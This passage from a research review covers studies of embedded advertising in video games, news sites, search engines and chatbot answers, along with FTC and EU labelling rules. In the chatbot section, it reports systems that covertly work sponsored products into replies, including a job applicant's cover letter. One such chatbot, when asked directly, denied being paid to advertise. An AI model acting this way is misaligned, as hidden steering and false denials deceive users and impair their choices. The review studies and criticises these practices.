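More immersive technology can have the same effect. In *The same video game in 2D, 3D or virtual reality* (Roettl and Terlutter, 2018), 237 people played one of three versions of a jumping game. Players remembered the brands best in 2D, less well in 3D and least well in virtual reality. Limited attention may not fully explain this, because in a follow-up with 53 people the 3D version placed the lowest mental load on players, yet it had produced worse memory than 2D.

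Players can still remember a brand they use in a game. Chambers cites a study in which 36 people recalled 30% of a game's built-in brands immediately after playing and nearly 15% five months later. Hilgard and colleagues cite another study in which people who drove a Holden Monaro in *Gran Turismo* were more likely to remember the brand.

### Attitude to the brand

Players who remembered a brand better did not reliably think better of it. Herrewijn and Poels found that the position of their billboards made no significant difference to players' attitudes or intentions to buy. They had expected this, since a short race was unlikely to change anyone's opinion of Twix. Roettl and Terlutter found that attitudes to the brands were the same in all three versions of their game, despite the differences in memory. Cauberghe and De Pelsmacker (2010) also found that making a brand more prominent in an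 advergame improved recall without improving attitudes.

Hilgard and colleagues tested much closer integration, in which the player had to use the product to survive. They modified the shooting game *Doom* so that the player had only one gun. Some of the 176 students got a realistic AR-15 rifle, and others got an invented plasma rifle with identical properties. Each gun came in a strong and a weak version. The strong version was accurate and loud, and did more than three times as much damage per shot. If using a good product in a game improves its reputation, students given the strong AR-15 should have thought more highly of the real rifle afterward than students given the weak one.

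After 15 minutes of play, the guns the students had used in the game had not changed their attitudes to the AR-15 or their intentions to buy one. The data on attitudes were about 50 times more likely under a model that used only the students' gender and politics than under one that also included the guns they had used. For intentions to buy, the ratio was about 20 to 1. The evidence was weaker against the more specific prediction that a strong AR-15 would improve the gun's image and a weak one would harm it, at about 3 to 1 for attitudes and 2 to 1 for intentions to buy.

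This null result has several possible explanations. The experiment took place a few months after the Newtown school shooting, in which the AR-15 had featured prominently, so many students had probably made up their minds about the gun. A buyer who knows nothing about running shoes is easier to influence. Players also had no reason to pay attention to the gun's name, because they had nothing to compare it with.

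Some evidence supports the other side. Van Berlo and colleagues compared advergames and found that those that let players pick up, throw or collect the brand's logo were more persuasive, by about 0.13 on the correlation scale. Neither putting the logo in the centre of the screen nor letting players handle the product itself made a reliable difference. The result for handling logos was barely statistically significant and came from one of several exploratory tests, so it justifies little more than running an experiment.

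*Brands in a game or a game for brands?* found in three experiments that children liked a brand more, and were more inclined to buy it, after playing an advergame than after seeing an ad placed in an ordinary game. Children may be a special case, though, because in van Berlo and colleagues' analysis the effect on attitudes and buying intentions shrank as participants got older. The average participant was under 12 in half of the data sets that reported age, so the overall figure is a poor estimate for adults.

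### Recognition as advertising

There are two plausible reasons why people are less likely to recognize an advergame as advertising, and van Berlo and colleagues could not separate them. A game has fewer of the signs that mark an ordinary ad, such as a commercial break, and playing it takes attention that people need to work out who is trying to persuade them.

Integrating a brand more closely into a game does not always make the advertising harder to recognise. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022), a review of 39 studies of children and teenagers, reports one experiment in which closer integration increased children's persuasion knowledge, meaning their understanding that the game was trying to persuade them.

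That study was *Age-dependent effects of food advergame brand integration and interactivity* (Rifon, Quilliam and colleagues, 2014). It tested 376 American children aged 5 to 10, with an average age of just over 7, using a game that advertised a cereal called Honey O's. The researchers randomly assigned some children to play the game and others only to watch it, as they would a television ad. The brand was part of the game in one version and appeared in the background in the other. A control group had a game with no brand.

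Children showed more persuasion knowledge when the brand was part of the game than when it was in the background. Those who played the game showed more than those who watched it, and older children showed more than younger ones. Packer and colleagues add that the differences were modest, that persuasion knowledge was very low in every group, and that there were some concerns about bias in the study. The children also decided how long to play, so some groups may have seen the brand for longer.

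The result still deserves weight because it comes from random assignment within one game, while most of the evidence for lower recognition compares a game with a different medium. Both findings can be true. Turning a commercial into a game removes the boundary between advertising and entertainment, which makes the advertising harder to recognise. Once that boundary is gone, giving the brand a bigger part in the game may make it more visible.

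An experiment with 98 Dutch teenagers, which Packer and colleagues also review, supports the idea that visibility helps people recognise advertising. The teenagers played a pizza-making game that showed the Domino's logo, the logo of an unfamiliar brand called Nonna's, or no logo. They recognised the game's commercial purpose more often with the Domino's logo than with no logo. The Nonna's logo made no significant difference, which suggests that a brand name helps people recognise advertising only if they know it is a brand.

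Separate ads can go unnoticed too. In an Australian experiment with 156 children aged 7 to 12, 31% were aware of advertising when it was a banner, 60% when it was an advergame and 80% when it was a video they watched for a reward. Only the result for the video was statistically significant. Even so, this study comes closest of these to comparing adjacent and embedded ads, and it doesn't support the idea that putting an ad in its own box is enough to make people notice it.

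Recognizing the persuasion did not clearly protect the children either. In the cereal study, building the brand into the game made children more aware of the persuasion, but it also raised their expectations of how tasty and healthy the cereal would be. The effect on expectations depended on their age and whether they played.

Other studies have produced mixed evidence on whether persuasion knowledge makes children less susceptible to advertising. Neyens, Smits and Boyland (2017) assigned 940 children to a Coco Pops advergame, a television ad or no ad. Children who played the advergame had the most positive attitudes to the brand and less persuasion knowledge than those who saw the television ad, but persuasion knowledge was unrelated to whether children intended to pester their parents for the cereal. In a Belgian experiment with 125 children, however, those without persuasion knowledge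 developed a more positive attitude to the advertised brand than those who had it. Packer and colleagues found no protective effect of greater understanding across the studies they reviewed.

### What players choose

Most of the experiments that vary a brand's place within a game measure only memory and attitudes, so few show whether closer integration changes what people choose.

Behaviour can also change in ways the advertiser did not intend. *Playing advergames that promote fruit increases energy-dense snack intake among children* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 270 children aged 8 to 10 to one of four conditions, with memory games that differed only in what they advertised. Even the games that advertised fruit led children to eat more high-calorie snacks. Counting only how many children chose the advertised product would not have revealed this effect.

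Companies have claimed larger effects. A representative of Cybergun, which makes replica guns, said that American sales of its FAMAS model "exploded" after *Call of Duty* made the rifle one of the best weapons in the game. Hilgard and colleagues quote this as a reason for their experiment. Cybergun arranges licences between gun makers and game companies, so it stood to gain from the claim, and there was no comparison group. But *Call of Duty* players spend many hours choosing between guns, and a 15-minute experiment with one gun cannot reproduce that.

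Most studies cover only a short period. Agante and Pascoal (2019), in *How much is "too much" for a brand to use an advergame*, note that earlier research concentrated on the immediate effects of playing once. They add that the few longer studies found that a single session had no delayed effect and that the effect weakened with repeated play. More recently, Jimenez-Duarte and Castilla-Cebrian (2026), in *Neuromarketing and the gaming consumer*, reviewed 54 studies of marketing and games and found that most measured outcomes immediately or at a single point in time.

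### How far the comparison holds for assistants

Like players, people who use an assistant have a goal and are concentrating on it. They also can't skip an embedded ad before reading it, just as a player can't finish some missions without passing the billboard. However, readers have more time than players racing a kart, and can stop to reread a paragraph.

Users who ask an assistant about shoes will probably remember the Merrow Glide better than players in a racing game remember a roadside billboard, because shoe names are what the users asked for, while the billboard distracts players from the race. But because their attention is limited, users will probably still give little thought to why the assistant mentioned that shoe.

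The cereal study may also overstate how well people would recognize advertising in an assistant's answers. A box of Honey O's has no obvious reason to be in a game except as an ad, so making it more visible gives children a useful clue. Shoe advice is full of brand names even when nobody has paid, so a more prominent mention of Merrow could look like either a paid promotion or a confident recommendation. Merrow is also more like Nonna's than Domino's, because a beginner may never have heard of it.

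The biggest difference is that players are not asking for advice. Van Berlo and colleagues explain the persuasive effect of advergames mainly through feelings, with players transferring the pleasure and excitement of the game to the brand. Someone can drive a particular car in a game without being told they should buy it. An assistant gives reasons, compares products and can mention a rival's faults to someone who wants to know what to choose. This could make steering by an assistant considerably more powerful than placing a product in a game. On the other hand, an adult about to spend $150 on shoes may think harder than a child picking a snack.

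With those differences in mind, the game evidence supports a few predictions about assistants. Fewer people should recognise an unlabelled ad embedded in an answer than a separate ad they have looked at, but a separate ad they ignore may be recognised no more often. Recognition should not fall steadily as the ad takes up more of the answer. One mild sentence about Merrow's returns policy could be harder to recognise as an ad than a reply that praises the Glide in every paragraph, even though the longer reply does more to steer the user's choice.

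Recognising an ad inside an answer should also give users only weak protection, at least when they can't easily find out what the answer would have been without it. The game experiments give reason to expect that embedded ads would have some effect on users' choices, but they don't show that this effect would be larger than that of an ad card beside the answer. An experiment with an assistant would need to measure recognition and choice in the same people, because in games a brand's effect on one outcome has been a poor guide to its effect on another.

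## Studies of ads in news, search and television, and the labelling rules

An ad card below an assistant's answer looks much like a search ad or a banner on a news site, while an ad written into the answer is more like a sponsored article. Researchers have tested how often people notice these older kinds of ads and what they do when they notice them. Most legal rules on disguised advertising are based on the assumption that people can protect themselves if they can tell that something is an ad.

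### Sponsored articles that look like news

Native advertising is made to look like the unpaid content around it. On a news site, it is usually an article with an ordinary headline and photo, and a small label may be the only sign that a company paid for it.

The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments in which Wojdynski and Evans tested these labels. In the first, 242 people read a page with two stories, one of which was an ad. Its label had one of four wordings and appeared at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of the page. Only 17 people (7%) identified the ad as advertising. Participants were seven times more likely to do so if the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it said "brand voice" or "presented by".

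The second experiment tracked readers' eyes and found that 40% looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. That is about 63% of all readers if the three groups were equal in size, but only 17% of readers identified the article as advertising. Most of those who looked at the label apparently didn't take in what it meant. Still, Wojdynski and Evans found that attention to the label helped to explain why some positions worked better than others.

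*The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) reports a larger test with a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most of them read an article about mobile banking with a label showing that Bank of America had sponsored it. The researchers varied the label's wording and visibility, and whether the bank's logo appeared next to it. Only 9% of the people who read the labelled article recognised it as advertising.

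| Feature of the label | Version | Readers who recognised the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| Wording | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| Wording | "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
| Visibility | Small, light grey text | 5.5% |
| Visibility | Large text on a red background | 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| Sponsor's logo | Present | 10.5% |

Clearer wording more than tripled recognition, but even the bluntest label left almost nine in ten readers unaware. (The difference the logo made was only marginally significant in the basic analysis.)

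These figures probably understate what people can recognise. Amazeen and Wojdynski asked people whether the page had contained any advertising, then where it was and why they thought so. Almost half said they had seen advertising, but the researchers counted only those who pointed to the article or the page as a whole. They acknowledge that some readers may have taken "advertising" to mean banners.

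Hyman and Franklyn, in *Going Native*, got a higher figure by showing people examples and asking which ones they thought were paid content. On average, 37% thought so for 16 native ads, compared with 81% for five regular ads. The measured size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how the question is asked, but a gap of 44 percentage points between the formats is hard to explain by measurement alone. Some of the gap may come from the ads themselves, since the two groups contained different ads.

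Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, compared people's reactions to existing search and native ads with their reactions to the same ads with clearer labels. They concluded that some common-sense changes could greatly increase recognition of ads. The study was small, with 48 participants, according to the law firm Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*.

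Publishers have a reason not to make those changes. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, readers who recognised the sponsored article as an ad rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, while those who didn't rated it at 4.46. A third group, who saw the same text as ordinary news with a display ad in the middle, rated it at 4.39. A native ad seems to harm the publisher's reputation only when readers recognise it. However, readers weren't randomly assigned to recognise the ad, so those who did may have been more critical to begin with. Amazeen and Wojdynski also cite evidence that some publishers toned down their labels after advertisers complained that the ads were too easy to recognise.

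Few of these experiments measured whether disguising an ad made it more persuasive. Amazeen and Wojdynski point to two earlier studies in which covert ads were more persuasive than traditional ones because people did not perceive them as ads. In one, readers also found the covert format more informative and less irritating than a banner. A sponsored article could therefore persuade people partly because it is better to read.

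### A notice on television

*This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* (van Reijmersdal, Boerman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on a television notice that named the sponsor. The researchers showed 221 teenagers aged 13 to 17 an episode of an MTV programme in which the presenter visits the shop of Alive Shoes, a brand almost none of them had heard of, and talks to the brand's creator. For 189 of the teenagers, the line "This program contains advertising by Alive Shoes" appeared in a corner of the screen for three or six seconds. The other 32 saw no notice.

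The notice did not make the teenagers more likely to see the item as advertising. They rated their agreement that it was advertising at 5.4 out of 7 with the notice and 5.5 without it. The notice also did not lower their opinion of the brand, which was about 4.1 in both groups. But it made the brand easier to remember. Afterwards, 35% of those who saw the notice named Alive Shoes, compared with 9% of those who did not see it.

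Most of the teenagers seem to have missed the notice, since 60% of those shown the version with it said there wasn't one. But even the 52 who later identified the correct wording liked the brand as much as the control group did, though they understood the item's persuasive purpose somewhat better.

Unlike the newspaper readers, these teenagers had little trouble recognising the ad when asked directly. The notice added little because a presenter touring one company's shop for four minutes already gave them plenty of clues. The advertising did not lower their opinion of the brand, but with only 32 people in the control group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

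Adults may respond differently. In an earlier study with the same episode, a six-second notice made adults more likely to recognise the advertising. This made them more critical of it, and therefore less positive about the brand. But that analysis included only viewers who remembered the notice, and they may have been more alert or sceptical than the rest.

The result for memory makes it harder to design a label for an assistant, because a notice that names the sponsor also mentions the sponsor again. "Merrow paid for this sentence" would be a clear disclosure, but it might also help a beginner who had never heard of Merrow remember the name.

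### Paid results in a search engine

Search ads are the nearest older equivalent of the card, because they answer a request the user has just typed and sit in a separate, labelled block. Lewandowski (2017), in *Users’ Understanding of Search Engine Advertisements*, tested whether people can tell search ads from unpaid results. In December 2013, a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users looked at five screenshots of Google results pages and marked the ads on some and the unpaid results on others.

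Only 1.3% of participants marked every area correctly on all five pages. Another 9.6% made no false identifications but missed something. The share who got everything right on a page ranged from 35% on the easiest, a search for help with taxes, to 7.6% on the hardest, a laptop search whose results mixed ads with pictures of products.

The 1.3% figure overstates the problem, because a single omission anywhere was enough to fail. Depending on the page, 12% to 32% of participants mistook an ad for an unpaid result or the reverse. That is still a lot, given that all of them had used the search engine in the previous three months and 91% had rated their search skills as good or very good. In a later survey of 2,012 German users, Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) found that those who knew less about search engines were more likely to trust Google.

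Lewandowski then tested how a label affects people's choices. Participants imagined they were entering a cooking competition and marked the results they would click on for "calamari recipe". Half saw a plain list, and the other half saw the same list with the first two results shaded yellow and labelled as ads. None of the results was really an ad, so any average difference between the two halves comes from the label.

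| Participants | Chose the top result, unlabelled | Chose the top result, labelled as an ad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently identified ads in the earlier tasks (96 people) | 64.4% | 21.6% | −42.8 points |
| Everyone else (904 people) | 58.0% | 40.3% | −17.7 points |

Across the whole sample, the label reduced the share who chose the top result from about 59% to 38%. This is some of the best evidence that people discount ads they recognise, because only the label changed and it was hard to overlook at the top of the page. The drop also suggests that many people who failed the strict marking test still reacted to a yellow box.

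This finding calls for caution because the experiment compared people who were already good at spotting ads with people who were not, and the first group may also have disliked ads more. Only 51 people in that group saw the labelled page. The experiment also doesn't show that they discounted the ad by the right amount. Most people wanted the same recipe when it had no label, so anyone who skipped it because of the label may have missed a good result. Google has also changed its design since 2013, and Lewandowski expected the newer layouts to make ads even harder to distinguish from other results.

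A field study of ads in restaurant searches suggests a weaker form of discounting, in which recognising an ad does not cancel its effect. Navdeep Sahni, one of the researchers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that people who respond to such ads can generally spot them in their typical format. But people who saw an ad and didn't click it were still much more likely to call the restaurant than people who saw no advertising.

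INFORMS's *Researchers Find that ‘Native Advertising’ Builds Credibility, Not Perceived as “Tricking” Visitors* (2019) offers a favourable interpretation of this, which is that people use native ads as one step in their own research. Someone who learns of a restaurant from an ad can check its menu and reviews before calling, and a user can check a shoe on a Merrow card in much the same way. A steered answer is harder to check because the sponsor has also influenced the comparison with rival shoes.

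Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2023) point out in *Commercialized Generative AI* that lists of search results put paid and unpaid items in separate blocks, yet few people can tell them apart. Continuous text has no such blocks. In a small pilot study, they had chatbots write brands into short texts, and three people scored how unobtrusive the ads were, from 0 to 2. Most attempts to put a brand into a summary of Turkey's 2018 election scored 0, but a cake recipe that listed Nescafé among its ingredients scored 2. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, also expect that ads could be harder to recognise when they are put into generated answers.

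### Overlooked ads and discounted ads

An ad can fail to influence someone because they never look at it, or because they read it but give it less weight knowing that somebody paid for it. Neither leads to a sale, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from sales figures.

Banners mostly fail in the first way. The University of Georgia notes that people have become good at ignoring display ads online, a habit usability researchers call "banner blindness". People are responding to shape and position, so they can miss a useful link because it looks like a banner. They would be unlikely to do that if they were judging its source. A user who never reads the card about the Merrow Glide has made no judgement about Merrow.

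We can therefore infer little from this habit about how the same user would handle a paid sentence in the middle of an answer. Suppose 100 beginners are shown the card but only 30 read it, and one in ten people who read Merrow's message buy the Glide because of it. The card then produces 3 extra sales. If the same message appears inside the answer, where all 100 read it, it produces 10. The users are equally gullible in both cases, since nobody discounts the message in either.

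If a clear label halved the embedded ad's effect, the ad would still produce 5 extra sales, more than the card did. An embedded ad that people recognise and partly discount can therefore have more influence than an adjacent ad they ignore.

An experiment that found more sales from embedded ads would not show that the ads deceive people. The extra sales might come only from more people reading the offer, and some may be glad they did. To separate attention from deception, researchers need to know who read each ad, for example from eye tracking, and then compare how much those readers believed it.

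Ignoring ads also protects people only as long as the layout stays the same. Zelch and colleagues recall that search engines at first kept ads in a separate column on the right. Studies showed that users concentrated on the top results, and ads now typically appear above the unpaid ones. On one mobile page that Lewandowski reproduces, the user had to scroll past the ads to reach the first unpaid result. A provider that now puts ad cards below the assistant's answer could similarly move them somewhere more prominent without embedding ads in the answer itself.

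### The American rule on disguised ads

US law has a general ban on deceptive practices but no separate rule for ads in assistants. The FTC's 2015 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* explains how the agency applies that ban to ads that look like something else. An ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about what it is or who is behind it, in a way that is likely to affect their choices. The FTC considers the "net impression" of the whole ad. An ad can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority, and even if every claim about the product is true.

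The FTC applied this principle to print in the 1960s, when it considered a newspaper ad written like a feature column about local restaurants, their chefs and their prices. The agency decided that the column needed a clear notice that it was an ad, and suggested the word "ADVERTISEMENT". It also warned that an ad could copy an article so exactly that even this word would not keep it from deceiving readers.

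An unlabelled ad embedded in an assistant's answer closely fits the policy's description of a deceptive ad. The FTC holds that people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, and that hiding that someone paid for a higher ranking is deceptive. Someone who asks an assistant about running shoes presumably expects relevance to decide the answer too. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff applied the principle to generative AI, writing that its output should clearly distinguish organic from paid content, and that people should know if a response steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

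A label can solve the problem if it uses plain words, is easy to notice and appears at the same time as the claim. A notice on the page that opens after a click comes too late, and one in an assistant's terms of service would presumably also fail. A label directly beside an inserted sentence could meet these conditions. The steered answer is harder to label because the FTC's policy also counts disparaging claims about a competitor's products as advertising claims, and a label on the praise for the Glide would not cover those.

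The card can meet the labelling rules much more easily. The FTC accepts that some ads are obvious even without a label, such as a picture of a sports car with an invitation to come and drive it. A card with Merrow's logo, a photo of the shoe and a slogan might well qualify. But the word "Sponsored" does not guarantee that a less obvious ad complies, because the FTC judges a disclosure by whether reasonable people perceive the ad as advertising. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, 88% of readers missed the sponsor of an article labelled "paid advertisement", so a publisher cannot safely assume that the label is enough.

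### European rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator does not have to prove that they changed anyone's decision. One is using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. Another, which the EU added in 2019, is providing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking.

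Lawmakers didn't write either item with chatbots in mind. It is debatable whether an answer composed for one person counts as editorial content in the media. When a user asks for shoes and receives a list of three, the item on search results fits better, because the directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology produces it. If Merrow pays to have the Glide named first and the assistant doesn't disclose this, the provider is probably breaking the rule.

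The list less clearly covers a payment that only adds a doubt about the Larch without changing the ranking. A regulator might have to use the directive's general provision against hiding commercial intent, which applies only if the omission is likely to change the average consumer's decision. That requires evidence about consumer behaviour, which the list was meant to make unnecessary. A clearly labelled card doesn't raise these difficulties.

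The Digital Services Act requires more detailed disclosure. For every ad, a platform must let the user see in real time that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main criteria used to choose who sees it. Disclosing those criteria could help with ads aimed at something the user once confided, a problem that an ordinary label does not address.

However, this duty applies to "online platforms", which the act defines as services that store information and disseminate it to the public at their users' request. A social network does this, but an assistant that answers one person in private does not clearly do so. If the European Commission designated an assistant as a very large online search engine, it would have to keep a public archive of its ads, but the duty to label each ad would still apply only to platforms. Where that duty applies, a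 provider can easily attach the required details to a card or an inserted sentence, but a steered answer may have no separate unit to attach them to.

A labelled ad can still be unlawful. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans misleading and aggressive practices, and the Digital Services Act stops platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data, such as data about their health. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

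Most shopping advice does not cause the significant harm that the act requires. A beginner who spends $60 too much on the Glide has hardly lost enough to qualify. The act's preamble also states that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A stronger case would be an assistant that hid a lender's sponsorship and talked someone already in debt out of a cheaper loan. Even then, a regulator would need to show which loan the person would otherwise have chosen.

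## User studies of ads in chatbot answers

Readers of news sites often miss the label on a sponsored article, and search engine users only partly discount the ads they recognise. Several research groups have since put ads into chatbot answers and asked people what they noticed, how good they found the answers and what they thought of the ads.

### A chatbot that works products into its replies

The most detailed of these studies is *Ads That Talk Back* (2025), by Tang, Sun and colleagues. They built a chatbot that picked a product to suit the topic of the conversation, inferred a profile of the user from earlier messages, and prompted an LLM to work the product into its reply. In their example, the system infers that someone planning a trip to Seoul is a man in his mid-thirties who likes travel, and adds Expedia to the itinerary.

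The researchers recruited 179 American adults and told them that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants did three set tasks, which included reviewing a film or book and planning something such as a weekend away. They then chose a task of their own and used the chatbot freely for three minutes. About a third had a chatbot without ads, a third had one with unlabelled embedded ads, and a third had one with labelled embedded ads. Half of each third used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other half used the older and weaker GPT-3.5. This left only 28 to 31 people in each of the six groups. (The published group sizes add up to 176, not 179.)

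The label was a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of every reply that contained an ad. Clicking it opened a window that named the advertised products and explained why the user was seeing them. Because the label applied to the whole reply, a user who didn't click it had to work out which part was an ad.

The chatbot advertised a product about eight times per conversation on average. Some of these ads were easy to overlook. When a user asked for help with a portfolio website, the chatbot put a link to LinkedIn among the lines of code. In another conversation, it drafted a cover letter for a teacher and added a sentence saying the teacher creates classroom materials with Canva, a design tool. An applicant who sent that letter would have promoted Canva to an employer in their own name.

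### Noticing a brand without noticing an ad

In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed that the chatbot mentioned products or brands. Fewer realised that these mentions were advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed they were included because they are popular and trustworthy. Another, who was writing a story, noticed a mention of Marvel but thought it was relevant to the plot.

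News coverage and commentary often repeat the simpler finding that half of the people in the study did not notice the ads. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, wrote that half of those who received "sponsored and disclosed ads" did not notice advertising language in the replies. The figure covers only the group with labelled ads, and it comes from a survey question about the "Sponsored" link. Tang and colleagues reported that 30 of the 58 people in that group (51.7%) noticed the link. With so few people, the true share could plausibly range from about 39% to 65%.

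The other 28 people missed the link, but some of them may have recognised the ads from the wording. Some of the 30 may have seen the link without knowing which product it referred to, since only two people clicked on it. The figure doesn't measure how many people recognised the unlabelled ads, because that group had no link to notice.

This figure is also not comparable with the 9% of readers who recognised Amazeen and Wojdynski's sponsored news article as an ad, because noticing a link when a survey asks about it is much easier than recognising that an article is an ad.

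The researchers also asked all participants whether they could tell when a chatbot was advertising to them. About 35% said they could, 35% said they couldn't, and 30% said it depended, for example on whether they had asked for a recommendation or whether the product seemed out of place. These answers measure confidence, which was a poor guide to the ability to recognize ads in Lewandowski's search study.

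Tang and Shin advise users to look for labels and sudden changes in tone, and to be more suspicious of little-known brands, because an LLM is likely to mention famous ones anyway. That advice would help with Merrow, the invented shoemaker, but it would have failed for many ads in their own experiment, where participants trusted mentions of LinkedIn and Coursera because those brands are famous.

A 2024 survey by Zelch and colleagues also found that, in a substantial number of cases, people did not notice brand or product placements in generated search results when they weren't expecting any. Expectations probably affected the results of Tang and colleagues' experiment too, because participants who had used ChatGPT before had no reason to think that a chatbot would carry ads. Now that ChatGPT does, users may be more alert, but they may also learn to look for ads in the card below the answer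 and read the answer itself less carefully.

### Better ratings with hidden ads

Participants rated the chatbot on qualities such as credibility, helpfulness and relevance before the survey mentioned advertising. Among those who used GPT-4o, the group shown unlabelled ads gave higher ratings for all three than the group shown no ads. The group shown labelled ads gave lower ratings than the unlabelled group on every part of the questionnaire, but still rated the chatbot as more helpful and credible than the ad-free group did.

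The abstract of the paper's 2024 version described this result as higher ratings for unlabelled ads. The 2025 version, which is the one to use, states that participants "preferred" responses with hidden ads. Both describe the same experiment, but "preferred" could mislead, because each participant used only one chatbot and did not choose between answers with and without ads. The preference is a difference between the average ratings of separate groups, and it appeared with GPT-4o but not clearly with GPT-3.5.

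The ratings were probably higher partly because the ads often came with links. Some participants took these for references and thought the chatbot was drawing on credible sources. If the links made the answers look better researched, an ad-free answer with real sources might have scored just as well. The ads did not make the answers more accurate. In separate tests of general knowledge and coding, adding them lowered GPT-4o mini's scores by 2 to 3 percentage points, and scores on four other tests changed little.

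Tang and colleagues also report that people who saw GPT-4o promote products without a label responded to those products 19.1% more positively than any other group did. Opinions of the products were 16.7% more negative with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4o, and one participant described the weaker model as "more of a salesperson". Since both models are now old, current ones can probably work a product into an answer even more smoothly.

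The groups were so small that these comparisons are imprecise, and the direction of the results is more informative than their size. If half the people in one group of 30 liked a product, the share in another group could differ by as much as 25 points by chance.

Tang and Shin go further and conclude that the ads influenced people's choices about products. Their evidence is mostly what participants said about themselves. For example, 21 people said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life, but that number includes people whose chatbot had no ads, and the suggestions included tips for baking bread. Showing that an ad changed a choice requires an experiment that records what people choose.

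### After they found out

When the survey began to ask about products and advertising, participants who had just rated the chatbot as helpful complained about bias and distraction, and some who noticed the label said they felt angry or tricked. Friestad and Wright described this kind of shift as a "change of meaning."

Fifty-three people mentioned worse answers as a drawback of ads in chatbots, 39 mentioned biased answers and 26 mentioned manipulation. These counts include people in the ad-free groups, who had to imagine such ads. But 22 people said the ads and product placements had reduced their trust in the chatbot.

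Few people used the label to find out more. About 18 instead asked the chatbot about the ads, often to make them stop, as in "Remove the portion about Nike, please." GPT-4o usually followed such requests over its advertising instructions, while GPT-3.5 did so less reliably. One person working on a cover letter repeatedly asked for the product links to be removed, but the final version still mentioned a website.

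In a more serious failure, one participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it answered no. The participant later complained that this was only "technically true". An LLM instructed to promote a product subtly is not a reliable source on whether it is doing so, and most users have no other source to consult.

The reactions show that many people object to hidden advertising when they learn of it, which matters if concealment is part of what makes advertising manipulative. The experiment had no ads beside the chatbot's answers, so the reactions don't show whether people would have minded those less. The participant who told the chatbot to forget about Reef Shoes and help plan an itinerary, for example, may dislike all advertising.

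### The same ad in four places

Tang and colleagues' chatbot was given the ad before it wrote each answer, so the rest of the answer could change as well. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the answer the same and moved the ad. They matched each of 258 real ChatGPT conversations with a short ad and made four versions, with the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They produced each version with and without a "Sponsored" label.

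In one case, a user asks about the advantages of the Booking app, and the ad is for Expedia. One labelled version of the answer ends with a line that suggests Expedia for bundled flights and hotels. In another version, a similar line follows the first sentence and interrupts the description of Booking. The median length was 25 words for the ads and 194 for the answers.

Raters compared two versions side by side on six questions, choosing one version or a tie for each. The four positions form six pairs, so the full set contains 18,576 judgments (258 conversations × 6 pairs × 6 questions × 2 label conditions).

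To turn these comparisons into a ranking, Ai and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each position a score, with the four scores adding up to 1. If people had no preference, every position would score 0.25. Leaving ties and the order of presentation aside, the scores have a simple meaning:

chance that raters pick A over B = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

Raters had a clear but modest preference for an ad late in the answer over one after it when the ads were unlabeled, and the opposite preference when they were labeled. Without a label, the late ad scored 0.352 for overall preference and the ad after the answer scored 0.281, so raters who chose between the two picked the late ad about 56% of the time (0.352 ÷ 0.633). With a label, the late ad scored 0.252 and the ad after the answer scored 0.364, so they picked the ad after the answer about 59% of the time.

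The question most closely related to manipulation was which version felt "more trustworthy and less manipulative". The table shows its scores alongside those for three other questions.

| Question | Label | Before the answer | Early | Late | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | No | 0.132 | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Preferred overall | Yes | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.252 | 0.364 |
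| More trustworthy, less manipulative | No | 0.117 | 0.230 | 0.374 | 0.279 |
| More trustworthy, less manipulative | Yes | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.223 | 0.432 |
| Ad easier to notice | No | 0.802 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.136 |
| Ad easier to notice | Yes | 0.605 | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.091 |
| More likely to click | No | 0.288 | 0.188 | 0.199 | 0.325 |
| More likely to click | Yes | 0.304 | 0.174 | 0.153 | 0.369 |

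When the ads were labeled, raters found the ad after the answer more trustworthy than the ad late in the answer in about 66% of the comparisons where they picked one. Without labels, they found the late ad more trustworthy in about 57% of such comparisons. Once people can see that a sentence is an ad, they prefer it to be separate from the answer.

### Trusting the ad that is hardest to see

Raters called an unlabelled ad late in the answer less manipulative than one after the answer, which seems to favour embedding. But the late ad was also the hardest of all to notice, with a visibility score of 0.017. Raters who saw a difference found the ad after the answer easier to notice about 89% of the time. On Susser and colleagues' account, being hard to notice counts against the late ad.

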